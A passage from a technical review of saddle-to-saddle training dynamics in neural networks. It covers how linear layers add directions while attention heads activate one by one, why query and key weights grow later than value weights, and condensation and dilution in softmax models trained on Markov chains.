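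**Smooth activations.** The proof requires h to have two continuous derivatives. This rules out feedforward layers with ReLU units, which have a kink at zero, but allows GELU, a smooth variant that vision transformers use. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) covers ReLU networks, but only their escape from the first saddle. The toy head has no feedforward layer, so it does not test this assumption.

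The equations above assume gradient flow, whereas training in practice takes finite steps. They change very little for plain gradient descent with step size η. Each step multiplies wᵢ by exactly 1 + ηgᵢ and uᵢ² − vᵢ² by 1 − η²gᵢ². With η = 0.01 and gᵢ = 2, wᵢ grows by 2% per step, while the difference, which is constant under gradient flow, shrinks by 0.04%. Gissin and colleagues proved that products of two weights need an exponentially small start under gradient descent as well. The toy head still showed the predicted stages when trained by stochastic gradient descent, so finite steps and random batches did not destroy them in that task.

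Adam, the optimizer used to train most transformers, departs further from the proof's setting. The plateaus in this proof come from slow exponential growth, which depends on tiny weights having tiny gradients. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size, so a tiny weight can move about as fast as a large one.

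## What each stage adds: a direction in the weights or a whole head

With diagonal weights, a stage can add only one diagonal entry. With full matrices, a stage can either add a direction to the weights that all the neurons or heads of a layer share, or switch on one neuron or head while the rest stay near zero. The loss curve may look the same either way, but the weights differ. Adding shared directions increases the rank of the layer's weight matrix at every stage, while switching on heads in turn means that most heads change very little until their own stage.

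Zhang, Saxe and Latham developed a framework that covers both cases. It writes one layer of a network as a sum over H units:

f(x) = g_out( Σᵢ φ(g_in(x); uᵢ) vᵢ )

A unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head. Its incoming weights are uᵢ, its outgoing weights are vᵢ, and φ is the operation it performs. The functions g_in and g_out stand for the layers before and after. For an attention head, uᵢ contains the query and key weights, and vᵢ is the value-output product, treated as a single matrix.

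### Small networks inside large ones

Suppose a network with one hidden neuron has reached the lowest loss it can, so its gradient is zero. A two-neuron network can compute the same function in several ways. One is to copy the neuron's incoming weights and divide its outgoing weight between the copies, for example splitting 3 into 1 and 2. Each copy's gradients are then multiples of the original neuron's gradients, so they are also zero. Another is to add a neuron whose weights are all zero. If φ is zero at zero weights, the new neuron's gradient is also zero, as it is for a diagonal entry whose two weights are both zero.

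The best solution of a narrow network is therefore a point of zero gradient in every wider one. Under mild conditions, it is a saddle point rather than a local minimum. Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari discovered these two constructions in 2000. Zhang, Saxe and Latham added two more. A new ReLU neuron can have weights proportional to those of an existing neuron, and a new linear neuron can be any linear combination of existing ones, provided the outgoing weights are adjusted to match. In their experiments, training visited saddles with zero, proportional or linearly dependent units, but not those made by splitting a unit.

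Invariant manifolds connect the saddles. These are smooth sets of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves. For example, two neurons with identical weights have identical gradients, so they stay identical. A neuron at zero stays at zero, proportional ReLU neurons keep their ratio, and linear neurons keep any linear dependence among them. On such a manifold the network acts like a narrower one. If one linear neuron has half the weights of another, it contributes a quarter as much, so the larger neuron could replace both if its outgoing weights were multiplied by 1.25. The effective units are those that remain after all such replacements.

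In this picture, a stage begins near a saddle with h effective units. The weights leave along a manifold with h + 1 effective units and approach a point of zero gradient on it, which is another saddle if more units would lower the loss. The theorems prove that these saddles and manifolds exist in any network of the form above, including deep ones, but not that training follows them. A random start almost surely lies on none of these manifolds, so the dynamics during the plateau must bring the weights close to one.

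### Directions that outgrow the others

In a linear layer, the data cause the network to learn one direction at a time. As the background section explained, the strongest direction outgrows the others during the first plateau. It does so in all H neurons at once, so the network ends up with one effective unit. Near the next saddle, the equations are again approximately linear but no longer include the directions already learned, so the strongest remaining direction outgrows the rest. Each component is spread over all the neurons, so no single neuron is special.

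Zhang, Saxe and Latham also looked for this pattern in real images. They trained two-layer linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden neurons to tell two handwritten digits apart, starting from weights of size 10⁻⁶. The loss dropped twice. The largest singular value of the first-layer matrix grew at the first drop and the second largest grew at the next, while the third stayed close to zero. The plateau between the drops was longer for digits that are harder to tell apart. In the linear network, the strength that governs this plateau was 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 and 1.38 for 3 and 5.

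### Heads that outgrow the others

Linear attention is attention without the softmax. A head then multiplies three sets of weights, its queries, keys and values, and near zero each set grows in proportion to the product of the other two. The simplest equation with this behaviour is

dv/dt = v²

whose solution is v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t). The growth rate relative to v is v itself, so a weight that is slightly ahead also grows faster in relative terms. The table follows two weights that start at 0.010 and 0.009.

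| Time | Started at 0.010 | Started at 0.009 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.82 |
| 90 | 0.100 | 0.047 | 0.47 |
| 99 | 1.000 | 0.083 | 0.08 |

Here a 10% lead becomes a factor of 12, whereas under exponential growth at equal rates the ratio would stay at 0.9 and both weights would reach ordinary size almost together. Smaller starting values increase the separation. If the weights start at 0.00010 and 0.00009, the smaller one has reached only 0.0009 when the larger one reaches 1.

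Zhang, Saxe and Latham derived a similar result for units that are quadratic in their incoming weights. They reduced each unit's motion to an equation in one variable and compared the times at which the units become large. When one unit reaches ordinary size, all the others are still of order α. This separation comes from the random initialization, so unlike in a linear layer, it remains even when the strengths are equal.

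The network is then close to the manifold on which one head is active and the rest are zero. Each further stage activates another head. In this case, the number of effective units is the number of active heads, and the weights are sparse across heads rather than low-rank across all of them.

### Effects of width, data and starting weights

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang, Saxe and Latham tested in simulations with three strengths in the data.

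| Change | Two-layer linear network | Linear attention with separate queries and keys |
|---|---|---|
| More neurons or heads | Hardly any effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Strengths closer together | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| Strengths exactly equal | Only the initial plateau remains | Later plateaus remain too |
| Larger random start | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

The number of attention heads matters because the largest starting weights tend to be closer together when there are more random draws. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, the two largest of ten are typically about 0.0154 and 0.0100, and under dv/dt = v² they reach 1 at times 64 and 99. The two largest of a hundred are typically about 0.0251 and 0.0215, and they reach 1 at times 39 and 46, so both the first wait and the gap after it are shorter. This toy calculation ignores the change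 in the gradient after the first head has learned, but it shows why adding heads can speed up learning even when the task needs only a few of them. It also suggests that the stages will be less distinct in a layer with many heads.

The mechanisms differ most clearly when the strengths are equal. The linear network then learns all the directions in a single drop in the loss, whereas heads still differ in their starting weights and activate at different times.

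The background section described linear networks that start from large low-rank weights and go through plateaus later in training. In another run, the weights started near a manifold with exactly as many effective units as the task needed. The loss fell exponentially from the start, with no plateaus, yet the network learned a low-rank solution. This run is a counterexample to the idea, often assumed, that an exponential loss curve is a sign of lazy training. Zhang, Saxe and Latham conjecture that the strength of feature learning depends on how far the starting weights are from manifolds with few effective units, and not only on the size of the weights.

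### Why tanh networks need not follow the pattern

For small initial weights to produce stagewise learning, the early growth must lead to an invariant manifold. The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with tiny weights at first behaves like a linear network, and its weights become nearly rank one. But tanh neurons with proportional weights cannot in general be replaced by one neuron. For example, tanh(2) is 0.96, whereas 2 tanh(1) is 1.52. Once the weights are large enough for the curvature to matter, they need not stay nearly rank one or approach a saddle with one effective unit.

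In a simulation, a network of 50 tanh neurons learned to imitate one with two neurons. Its weights were close to rank one just after the first drop in the loss, and the theory does not cover training after that point. A network with the activation x tanh(x), which is approximately x² near zero, did go through a saddle with one active neuron and then a solution with two. Low rank early in training is weak evidence for a saddle-to-saddle path, because a network can have low-rank weights without following such a path.

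### Linear attention on a regression task

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) traces in detail the mechanism that activates heads one by one in linear attention. Each input sequence contains N example pairs (x, y) and a query x_q whose y is missing. Within a sequence, y = wᵀx for a fixed vector w, but every sequence has a new w. The model therefore has to infer the relationship between x and y from the examples in the sequence, which is called in-context learning.

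The inputs have D coordinates and a covariance matrix Λ. The eigenvectors of Λ are the principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the inputs vary independently, and each eigenvalue λ is the variance along one of them. If the query and key matrices of each head have rank one, a head adds

v (βᵀk)(qᵀx_q)

to the prediction. Here v is a single value weight, k and q are the key and query vectors, and β is the average of y times x over the examples. Near zero, and up to a constant that sets the unit of time, the weights obey

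dv/dt = kᵀΛ²q

dk/dt = vΛ²q

dq/dt = vΛ²k

Multiplying by Λ² stretches the leading eigenvector the most, so k and q turn toward it (or its opposite) as they grow. When k and q both equal v times an eigenvector, the three equations reduce to dv/dt = λ²v². This is the equation from the table above with a rate that depends on the data. With the term that stops the growth included, it becomes

dv/dt = λ²v² − λ³c v⁵, where c = 1 + (1 + tr Λ/λ)/N

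and tr Λ is the sum of the eigenvalues. The head stops growing at v³ = 1/(λc). Then the next head starts on the next eigenvector.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues simulated this with four input coordinates, 31 examples per sequence and four heads. The eigenvalues were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In each of six runs from different random starts, the loss dropped four times, and the plateaus matched the values their formula predicts.

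| Eigenvectors learned | Predicted loss, 31 examples | Predicted loss, very long sequences | Relative time to learn the next one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.3 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.0 | – |

The last column uses the fact that learning an eigenvector from a given small start takes time proportional to 1/λ². Actual waits vary less, because inactive heads keep growing slowly during earlier stages.

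At each plateau the model carries out a recognisable regression method. After learning two eigenvectors, it projects the query onto the first two principal components and predicts y from those alone, which is called principal component regression. Once it has learned all of the eigenvectors, it approximates ordinary least squares.

The equations have a zero-gradient solution for every subset of the D eigenvectors, and these solutions give 2^D different functions, or 16 in this example. From a small initialization, training visits only D + 1 of them, adding eigenvectors in order of decreasing eigenvalue.

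### Merging the query and key weights

Many theoretical papers simplify attention by training the query-key product as one matrix U instead of two factors. In the regression task this removes the stages. A head then contributes v βᵀU x_q, a product of only two sets of weights, and the layer is equivalent to a two-layer linear network with a single output, which has only one mode to learn. U starts to grow in the direction of the whole matrix Λ², so all the eigenvectors enter at once, in proportion to their squared eigenvalues (16 : 9 : 4 : 1 in the example above).

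One head with a merged matrix can already express the full solution, so training doesn't pass saddles where only a few heads are active. Zhang, Singh and colleagues found only two sets of points with zero gradient, one at zero and the other containing the best solutions, with a single abrupt drop in loss between them. The time to leave zero is proportional to log(1/α) with merged weights but to 1/α with separate ones, where α is the scale of the initial weights. Their simulations of merged attention therefore used initial scales as small as 10⁻⁶, whereas those with separate weights went down only to 0.02 and still took several times as many steps.

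With at least D rank-one heads, the two versions can express the same functions, and both end at the same solution. They differ only in whether the query and key weights are trained as separate matrices. This directly supports the point that gradual rank growth depends on how the product is trained as well as on the data. It also gives reason for caution about theoretical results for merged attention, since real transformers keep the two matrices separate.

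With a softmax added to the same models, the merged version again had one drop and the separate rank-one version had several, with periods of slow learning in between. The argument about silent heads does not carry over directly, because a softmax head with zero query and key weights averages all the tokens instead of outputting zero. In this task the average is uncorrelated with the correct answer, so the model can't learn anything until the query-key product grows. That probably explains why the softmax runs resembled the linear ones, but the two may differ on tasks where a plain average is useful.

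Softmax heads can also specialise during the same phase of training. In *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) studied a model that solves several regression tasks at once. They proved that, from suitable starting weights, each head specialises in one task. After a slow warm-up, the heads all specialise in a single phase, during which the loss falls rapidly.

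### Heads with more than one direction

When heads are rank-one, activating a head and adding a direction are the same event, so the two can't be distinguished. Real heads have room for many directions. Zhang, Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with eight input coordinates, nine heads, and query and key matrices of rank R. The eigenvalues were proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

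| Rank R of each head | Eigenvectors learned at the conspicuous plateaus |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 0, 4 |

At the other predicted loss levels, the plateaus were brief or missing. Conspicuous plateaus occurred only when the model had to start a new head, which happens when the number of learned eigenvectors is a multiple of R. (The paper has it that the number divides R, but its own list of plateaus fits multiples.)

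All R pairs of key and query vectors in a head share one value weight. Starting a new head therefore means growing a key, a query and the value weight together from tiny values. Once the head is active, its value weight v is large and roughly constant, and the remaining pairs obey dk/dt = vΛ²q and dq/dt = vΛ²k, with the learned eigenvectors removed from Λ². These equations have the same form as those for a two-layer linear network, so the remaining pairs grow exponentially. From a start of 0.01, growth to ordinary size takes a time of about 99 for a new head under dv/dt = v², but only ln(100), or about 4.6, for a new pair in an active head under exponential growth at rate 1.

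Both mechanisms therefore operate in the same layer. New heads activate in an order that depends on their starting weights, while the query-key product inside an active head gains rank along directions set by the data. Most of the visible steps in the loss occur when new heads activate. Rank can grow between these steps with little or no visible effect on the loss curve, so counting steps in such a layer would underestimate the number of components the model has learned.

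### Predicting which eigenvector comes next

The equations above follow k and q once they have aligned with an eigenvector. To predict the alignment, Kunin and colleagues use a quantity they call utility. The alternating gradient flows procedure, introduced in the previous section, computes it for each inactive unit as

U(θ) = average over the data of f(x; θ) · r(x)

where f(x; θ) is what the unit would contribute with weights θ, and r(x) is the error left by the active units. An inactive unit's utility rises as the unit turns, and the running total is the score that has to reach the threshold.

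For a rank-one head in linear attention, the utility is

U = N v kᵀ(Λ² − Σ λⱼ²eⱼeⱼᵀ)q

with the sum running over the eigenvectors eⱼ that active heads have already learned. Among heads of a fixed total size, the largest value occurs when v, k and q have equal lengths and k and q lie along the unlearned eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Its size is Nλ²/(3√3) for a head of length 1. All inactive heads thus turn toward the same eigenvector, and the first to accumulate enough utility learns it. The data determine *which eigenvector* comes next, and the random start determines *which head* learns it.

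The waiting time is at least about √3/(Nλ²μ), where μ is the length of the largest inactive head's weight vector. Halving the eigenvalue λ quadruples this bound, and halving μ doubles it. It is only a lower bound because it assumes the head is aligned from the start. With products of three weights, alignment takes a fraction of the plateau that does not vanish as α shrinks, whereas with products of two it does. A head that starts slightly smaller but better aligned can therefore activate before the largest one. A numerical run of the full procedure, including alignment, closely matched the simulated training of linear attention.

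Kunin and colleagues' method of counting neurons as active or inactive fails for fully connected linear networks because each component is spread over all the neurons. They tracked perpendicular directions instead, and the procedure then becomes the greedy low-rank learning of Li and colleagues. This independently supports treating directions and units as different things.

A stage can also add a group of units. Kunin and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 18 neurons and a squaring activation to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 20 (modular addition). The network represented each number as a shifted copy of a pattern made of three cosine waves. It learned the waves from strongest to weakest, and its neurons split into groups that each shared a frequency. In their analysis, Kunin and colleagues assumed that all the neurons in a group activate together,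 and proved that six neurons are enough to learn one frequency completely.

### From two-layer proofs to deep networks

The embedded saddles and invariant manifolds have been proved to exist in networks of any depth. Several results about individual steps in shallow networks have also been proved, including that the strongest direction dominates in the linearised equations for the first plateau. For linear attention, Zhang, Singh and colleagues proved which functions correspond to zero gradient and calculated their losses. But their account of the order in which training reaches these functions assumes a form for the weights, based on partial derivations and simulations. The argument for repeated stages in Zhang, Saxe and Latham is likewise heuristic. A full proof would have to establish how close the weights must be to a manifold to reach the next saddle before drifting away from the manifold.

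For deep networks, they conjecture that each layer should add directions if φ is linear in the weights of a unit in that layer, and add units if φ is quadratic in them. In a three-layer linear network, for example, the second hidden layer should gain rank, which agrees with earlier work. They also simulated six deeper architectures, including a linear attention layer followed by two linear layers. In all six, the first layer had one effective unit after the first drop and two at the end of training. These networks had at most 50 units per layer and learned small artificial tasks, so the simulations illustrate the conjecture but don't test it at the scale of a language model.

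Proofs for deep nonlinear networks cover only the first step. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* shows that along the best direction for leaving zero, the largest singular value in layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other. In layer 16, this guarantees only a factor of 2, which is a bias toward low rank but far from rank one.

Transformers contain attention layers, feedforward layers and skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it to the output. Nobody has worked out which layers should gain a unit at a given stage. Skip connections also allow a network to add whole layers. Zhang, Saxe and Latham trained four-layer linear networks and found that those with a skip connection around one or two layers learned faster than the version without one, because the bypassed layers could stay near zero while the others learned.

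It is also unknown whether the embedded saddles are the only points of zero gradient that training can approach. If they were, the network at every plateau near such a point would be computing something a narrower network could compute.

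## Why query and key weights start to grow later than the others

In the diagonal transformer, the first entry to grow is always in a value-output product, not a query-key product. Softmax heads with full matrices show the same order when their weights start near zero. A head cannot reduce the loss by changing where it attends until it writes different outputs for different tokens, so the query and key weights barely move until other weights have grown.

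### The gradient of the query-key product

Write B for the value-output product W_V W_Oᵀ, and aᵢⱼ for the attention weight that token i gives to token j. The head's output for token i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼB

The query-key product affects this output only through the attention weights. Since these add up to one, raising the score sᵢⱼ of one token takes weight from all the others. The output then changes at the rate

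∂yᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ᵢ)B

where x̄ᵢ is the average of the tokens under the current attention weights. If B is zero, the head outputs zero wherever it attends, and this rate is zero too.

Let gᵢ be minus the derivative of the loss with respect to yᵢ. Leaving out the factor √d′, minus the gradient of the loss with respect to the query-key product is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ [(xⱼ − x̄ᵢ)B gᵢᵀ] xᵢᵀxⱼ

and gradient flow moves the two factors according to

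dW_Q/dt = G W_K

dW_K/dt = Gᵀ W_Q

The value and output weights obey equations of the same form, with Σᵢ x̄ᵢᵀgᵢ in place of G. That sum does not contain the query-key product. A softmax head with zero scores still averages its tokens, so the value-output product can start to learn from that average.

With an initialization scale of α = 0.01, B starts at order α², or 10⁻⁴. The value and output weights grow exponentially at a rate of order 1, while the rate for the query and key weights is about 10,000 times smaller. The rates become comparable only once B has grown to order 1.

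The formula also leads us to expect no such delay when the plain average of the tokens is useless for the task, as in the in-context regression of the last section. In that case Σᵢ x̄ᵢᵀgᵢ is also zero at the start, so neither product can grow before the other.

*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023) derives the gradient at zero query-key weights for a two-layer model and shows that it can direct attention to the right tokens once the output matrices hold the right associations. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* likewise finds that the values change before the attention scores when the value weights start at zero.

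### Condensation on a Markov chain

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, worked out what happens after the first plateau for a one-layer softmax model trained to predict the next token of a Markov chain, a sequence in which each token depends only on the one before. With probability λ, the next token repeats the current one. Otherwise, it is drawn from a fixed distribution π, in which one token is common and the other K − 1 are equally rare.

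The model has an embedding matrix E with one row per token, an output matrix U, and query and key matrices. It has no value matrix, so the product EU takes the place of B. All the weights start as random numbers of size α.

Near zero, the model attends evenly and predicts every token with probability 1/K. In a long sequence the average over positions is just the list of frequencies, so minus the gradient with respect to EU is

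π(π − 1/K)ᵀ

This matrix has rank one, so the embedding and output weights behave like a two-layer linear network with a single mode to learn. After a time of order log(1/α), all the embeddings lie along one direction r, with lengths proportional to the tokens' frequencies. This early alignment is called condensation, and *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports it in language models that start from small weights.

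Condensation leads to a second point of zero gradient, where the query and key weights are still zero and the model predicts the frequencies π whatever the current token is. Chen and colleagues proved that for small α the weights come within any chosen small distance of this point, while the query and key weights stay at most of order α^(2/3). Jacot and colleagues proved this step from the first saddle to the second for deep linear networks.

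The proof depends on the rare tokens being equally rare. Condensed weights give output scores proportional to π, but predicting the frequencies requires scores that match the logarithms of those frequencies. Both conditions can always be met when there are two distinct frequencies, but generally not when there are three or more.

An example with three tokens, whose frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and with λ = 0.8, shows what the model has left to learn. The table gives the loss of the best prediction at each level of knowledge.

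| What the prediction takes into account | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all tokens equally likely) | 1.10 |
| The overall frequencies | 0.95 |
| Also whether the current token is the common one | 0.59 |
| Also which rare token it is | 0.41 |

The first plateau is at 1.10 and the second at 0.95. Condensation alone achieves only a small part of the possible improvement, because attention spread evenly over a long sequence hardly depends on the current token.

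### Focus on the frequent token

At the second point EU is no longer small, so the query-key gradient is no longer zero. Chen and colleagues found that the linearised equations split into two independent parts. The embedding and output weights return to the point or stay where they are, while the query and key weights obey

dW_Q/dt = c rrᵀW_K

dW_K/dt = c rrᵀW_Q

with a positive constant c. The point is therefore a saddle, and every way of leaving it passes through attention. Only the parts of W_Q and W_K along r grow, so both matrices become nearly rank one.

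The constant c is proportional to λ, which makes sense because attention has nothing to learn if successive tokens are independent. Even after their gradient becomes non-zero, the query and key weights in the example grow much more slowly than the embedding and output weights did. Their rate c is about 0.023, compared with 0.217 for the embedding and output weights near zero. Growth by a factor of 100 therefore takes about 204 units of time for the query and key weights and 21 for the embeddings.

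The resulting score between two tokens is proportional to the product of their frequencies, so every token attends more to the common token, and the common token does so most strongly. If the query-key product grows to a strength of 2 along r while the embeddings stay unchanged, the common token's attention to copies of itself rises from 60% to 87%, and each rare token's attention to the common token rises from 60% to 71%. The model then predicts the common token more confidently when it has just seen it, which improves its predictions because tokens tend to repeat.

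The theorem behind this phase assumes that the weights come within a distance of order α of the saddle. The proof that they approach the saddle guarantees only a fixed small distance, so it does not establish the theorem's assumption.

### Dilution, and a second direction

In the next phase, the embeddings change in response to the new attention pattern. Gradient flow keeps all the weights along r, so a single number describes each token's embedding. The gradient through the attention scores increases this number for the common token and decreases it for the rare ones. Chen and colleagues proved that a weighted difference between the common and rare tokens' numbers grows exponentially near the saddle.

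A rare token's scores are proportional to its own number. If that number falls to zero in the example, the rare token's attention to the common one falls from 71% back to 60%, however strong the query-key product is. Chen and colleagues call this dilution. Their theorem covers only the start of the separation, when the query-key product is still growing and raises the scores. It does not prove that the scores eventually fall; the evidence for that is experimental.

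No matrix gains rank during dilution, but the predictions improve. A drop in the loss can therefore come from rearranging weights along a direction the model has already learned.

When all the embeddings lie on one line and the rare tokens are exactly alike, the model's loss in the example cannot fall below 0.59. Chen and colleagues showed that training can reach a degenerate point there, where the gradient is zero and nothing in the linearised equations pushes the weights off the line. They then made one of two rare tokens more frequent by a small amount δ and the other less frequent by the same amount. Near the degenerate point, the weights now leave the line at a rate of order δ, while any instability along the line is at most of order δ². The embeddings then gain a second direction, which can separate the rare tokens.

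This last theorem covers three tokens and a point where the gradient is only approximately zero (of order δ³). Based on their training runs, Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the cycle then repeats for the next most frequent token.

### How closely the training runs matched

For the synthetic experiments, Chen and colleagues trained the model on 100,000 sequences of 20 tokens, with λ = 0.8. The embeddings had 256 dimensions and the starting weights a standard deviation of 1/256, which is 16 times smaller than the common choice of 1/√256. The four tokens all had different frequencies. (The paper's main text gives them as 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, but its appendix describes a list that halves at each step.)

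The researchers plotted the loss, the cosine similarity between neurons' weight vectors, the attention maps and the paths of the embeddings. The embedding and output weights aligned first, while the query and key weights still looked random. The query and key weights then aligned during a large drop in the loss. Between steps 350 and 550, all the tokens increased their attention to the most frequent one. The rare tokens then withdrew attention from it, and their embeddings shrank, then grew again in a new direction. Later in training, the embeddings of the remaining tokens repeatedly shrank and regrew in a similar way.

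The order of events matches the theory, but the comparison is only qualitative. Chen and colleagues did not compare the growth rates with the predicted ones, or measure the gradient to test whether the plateaus lay near saddles. They also trained with Adam, whereas the theory assumes gradient flow. Adam largely compensates for small gradients, so the theory does not explain why the delay still occurred.

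Chen and colleagues then trained the same one-layer model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and TinyStories, a corpus of simple short stories. They followed a few frequent and less frequent tokens. In one WikiText sequence ending in "continue", this token's attention first spread out, then focused on the whitespace token, spread out again and finally settled on "continue" itself. The whitespace embedding kept growing while the other plotted embeddings shrank for a time. Results on TinyStories were similar. But even the most frequent tokens' embeddings sometimes shrank, which they attribute to variation between batches in a single pass through the data. With so few tokens and sequences, these plots illustrate the cycle but don't show how common it is.

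### From condensation to rank collapse

The same delay appears in a one-layer transformer with a value matrix and feedforward layers, which Chen and Luo (2025) studied on a two-class task in *From Condensation to Rank Collapse*. When all the weights have a small size α, the largest weight-dependent term in the loss is the product of the value weights and the weights of the two feedforward layers, which is of order α³. The query and key weights first appear in terms of order α⁵, so their gradients are smaller by a factor of order α².

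As the last section explained, products of three weights leave zero differently from products of two. Let S be the size of the three-way product. Chen and Luo proved that, in suitably rescaled time,

dS/dt ≥ 3S^(4/3)

so once S is positive, it would reach infinity in a finite time if the small-weight equations remained valid. They also proved that for random Gaussian starts S almost surely becomes positive. Their unit of rescaled time is proportional to 1/α, so the first plateau lasts for a time of order 1/α, whereas in *Focus and Dilution* it lasts for a time of order log(1/α).

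The remaining theorems are conditional. The value matrix condenses to a single direction if the weights at some point satisfy sign conditions that make them reinforce one another. In a synthetic run, the share of these conditions that held rose to nearly 1 within 200 steps. For the second-stage result, Chen and Luo assume that the value and feedforward weights settle almost completely, reaching a second saddle, while the query and key weights are still small. *Focus and Dilution* proves this for its simpler model.

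Under that assumption, G is nearly constant, and W_Q and W_K evolve as in a power iteration. If the two largest singular values of G are 0.3 and 0.2, then over 50 units of time the leading direction grows by a factor e^(0.1 × 50), or about 148, relative to the second. Divided by their norms, both matrices approach rank one if G has a single largest singular value, and rank at most k if k singular values are tied for largest.

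Chen and Luo call this rank collapse because they measure the whole matrix. The random starting matrices have full rank, and a growing rank-one change soon outweighs them, so the rank appears to fall. The learned change alone shows gradual rank growth, since it starts at zero and gains its first component.

The synthetic task was to find a marker token in a sequence of ten and report the token after it, shifted by an amount that depended on the marker. One head with 640 dimensions learned this under AdamW, which is Adam with separate weight decay (here set to zero). The starting weights were about ten times smaller than 1/√640. The loss fell quickly as the value and feedforward weights condensed, then stayed nearly flat for a long period. During this plateau, the query and key weights changed fastest, and their effective rank, another smooth measure of rank, dropped sharply.

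Chen and Luo checked whether the other weights had settled by comparing the singular vectors of those weights at neighbouring steps, and found them almost identical. This is a weak test, since small changes at each step can add up to a large one. Chen and Luo also inferred a nearby saddle from the flat loss, but a loss curve alone is not enough to support that inference.

A two-layer model trained on WikiText, with skip connections but no layer normalisation, went through the same sequence in both layers. It had only 64 dimensions, and its starting weights were about 18 times smaller than 1/√64. So the sequence has been observed on real text and in a second layer, but not yet with starting weights of the usual size.

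### Does attention lag on other tasks?

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, asked which weights move first and whether that order matters. Their main task is to decide whether a word of any length contains a target symbol. The model multiplies the share of attention on each symbol by an output weight, adds these products and subtracts 1. The result should be +1 or −1.

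Evenly spread attention cannot solve this. If the target occurs once in a word of 100 symbols, it receives 1% of the attention and needs an output weight of 200 to give +1. With that weight, a word containing only the target gives 199. When all the attention goes to the target, an output weight of 2 gives +1 for words of any length.

The model trains its attention scores directly, without separate query and key matrices, so any delay must come from the output weights, as in the formula for G. If all the output weights are equal, moving attention from one symbol to another does not change the output.

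Han and Ghoshdastidar proved that if attention starts out even and is trained first, for one gradient step, then for some target symbols no later choice of output weights can bring the loss close to zero. But taking one step on the output weights, then one large step on attention, and then training the output weights further can make the loss as small as desired. This successful schedule starts from exactly zero. The theorems apply to layers trained in turn and do not describe how the layers move when trained together.

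The evidence for joint training is experimental. Han and Ghoshdastidar trained small models on six tasks, with 50 random starts each. The tasks were detecting one symbol, detecting either of two symbols (OR), detecting both (AND), recognising even pairs, recalling which token followed an earlier one, and predicting a number from one relevant position. Even pairs are strings of a and b in which "ab" and "ba" together occur an even number of times, so their first and last letters match. The table gives test accuracy, except for the last row, which gives test loss.

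| Task | Joint training | Attention step, then output | Output step, attention step, then output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One symbol | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| OR | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| AND (more attention steps) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Even pairs | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Recall of a following token | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| Number from one position (loss) | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.01 |

Under joint training, attention clearly lagged behind the output layer on every task except even pairs. It stayed nearly uniform while the output weights separated, then began to concentrate on the relevant symbol or position. In the one-symbol task, the target's lead in attention reached 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127.

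On the even pairs task, the output layer led only briefly. Attention then grew as fast as the output weights and reached its final state before they did. Han and Ghoshdastidar measured attention differently on this task, by how well a straight boundary could separate the two classes after the attention layer, so the comparison of speeds depends partly on the measure.

The AND task is a different kind of exception, because attention lagged under joint training but could also learn when trained first or alone. Attention-only training reached an accuracy of 0.94. The model had four heads, whose random starting weights had a standard deviation of 1, compared with 0.1 or less for the other tasks. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that the output weights of some heads already favoured one of the targets by chance. That fits the formula, because the query-key gradient vanishes only when the value-output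 weights are small or treat all tokens alike. However, only joint training reliably got two heads to attend to the two different targets.

### Learning rates and the later course of attention

Query and key weights can start growing later and still catch up. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2026) analyses a one-layer model with merged query-key and value-output matrices and highly symmetric data. Under gradient flow, the strength of the value-output matrix grows like log t, and the strength of the query-key matrix grows like (log t)². The ratio of the two learning rates determines the constants in these growth laws.

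How far attention develops also depends on how quickly the other weights remove the error, since G contains the remaining error gᵢ as well as B. To separate the two effects, Vashisht and Ramaswamy fixed the share of attention on the informative tokens and trained only the value-output weights. With separate value and output matrices, the loss came close to zero with only 20% of attention on informative tokens, and above 40% sharper attention could reduce it little further. With a merged matrix, the loss fell more slowly, so sharper attention would have remained useful for longer.

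When all the weights were trained together, models with separate query and key matrices often predicted correctly with little attention on the informative tokens. Raising the learning rate of the query and key weights moved attention toward those tokens without reducing accuracy. A higher rate can also shorten the delay when these weights start small, but it cannot remove the delay when they start at exactly zero, because their gradient there is zero.

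## How attention heads specialise in turn on a Markov-chain task

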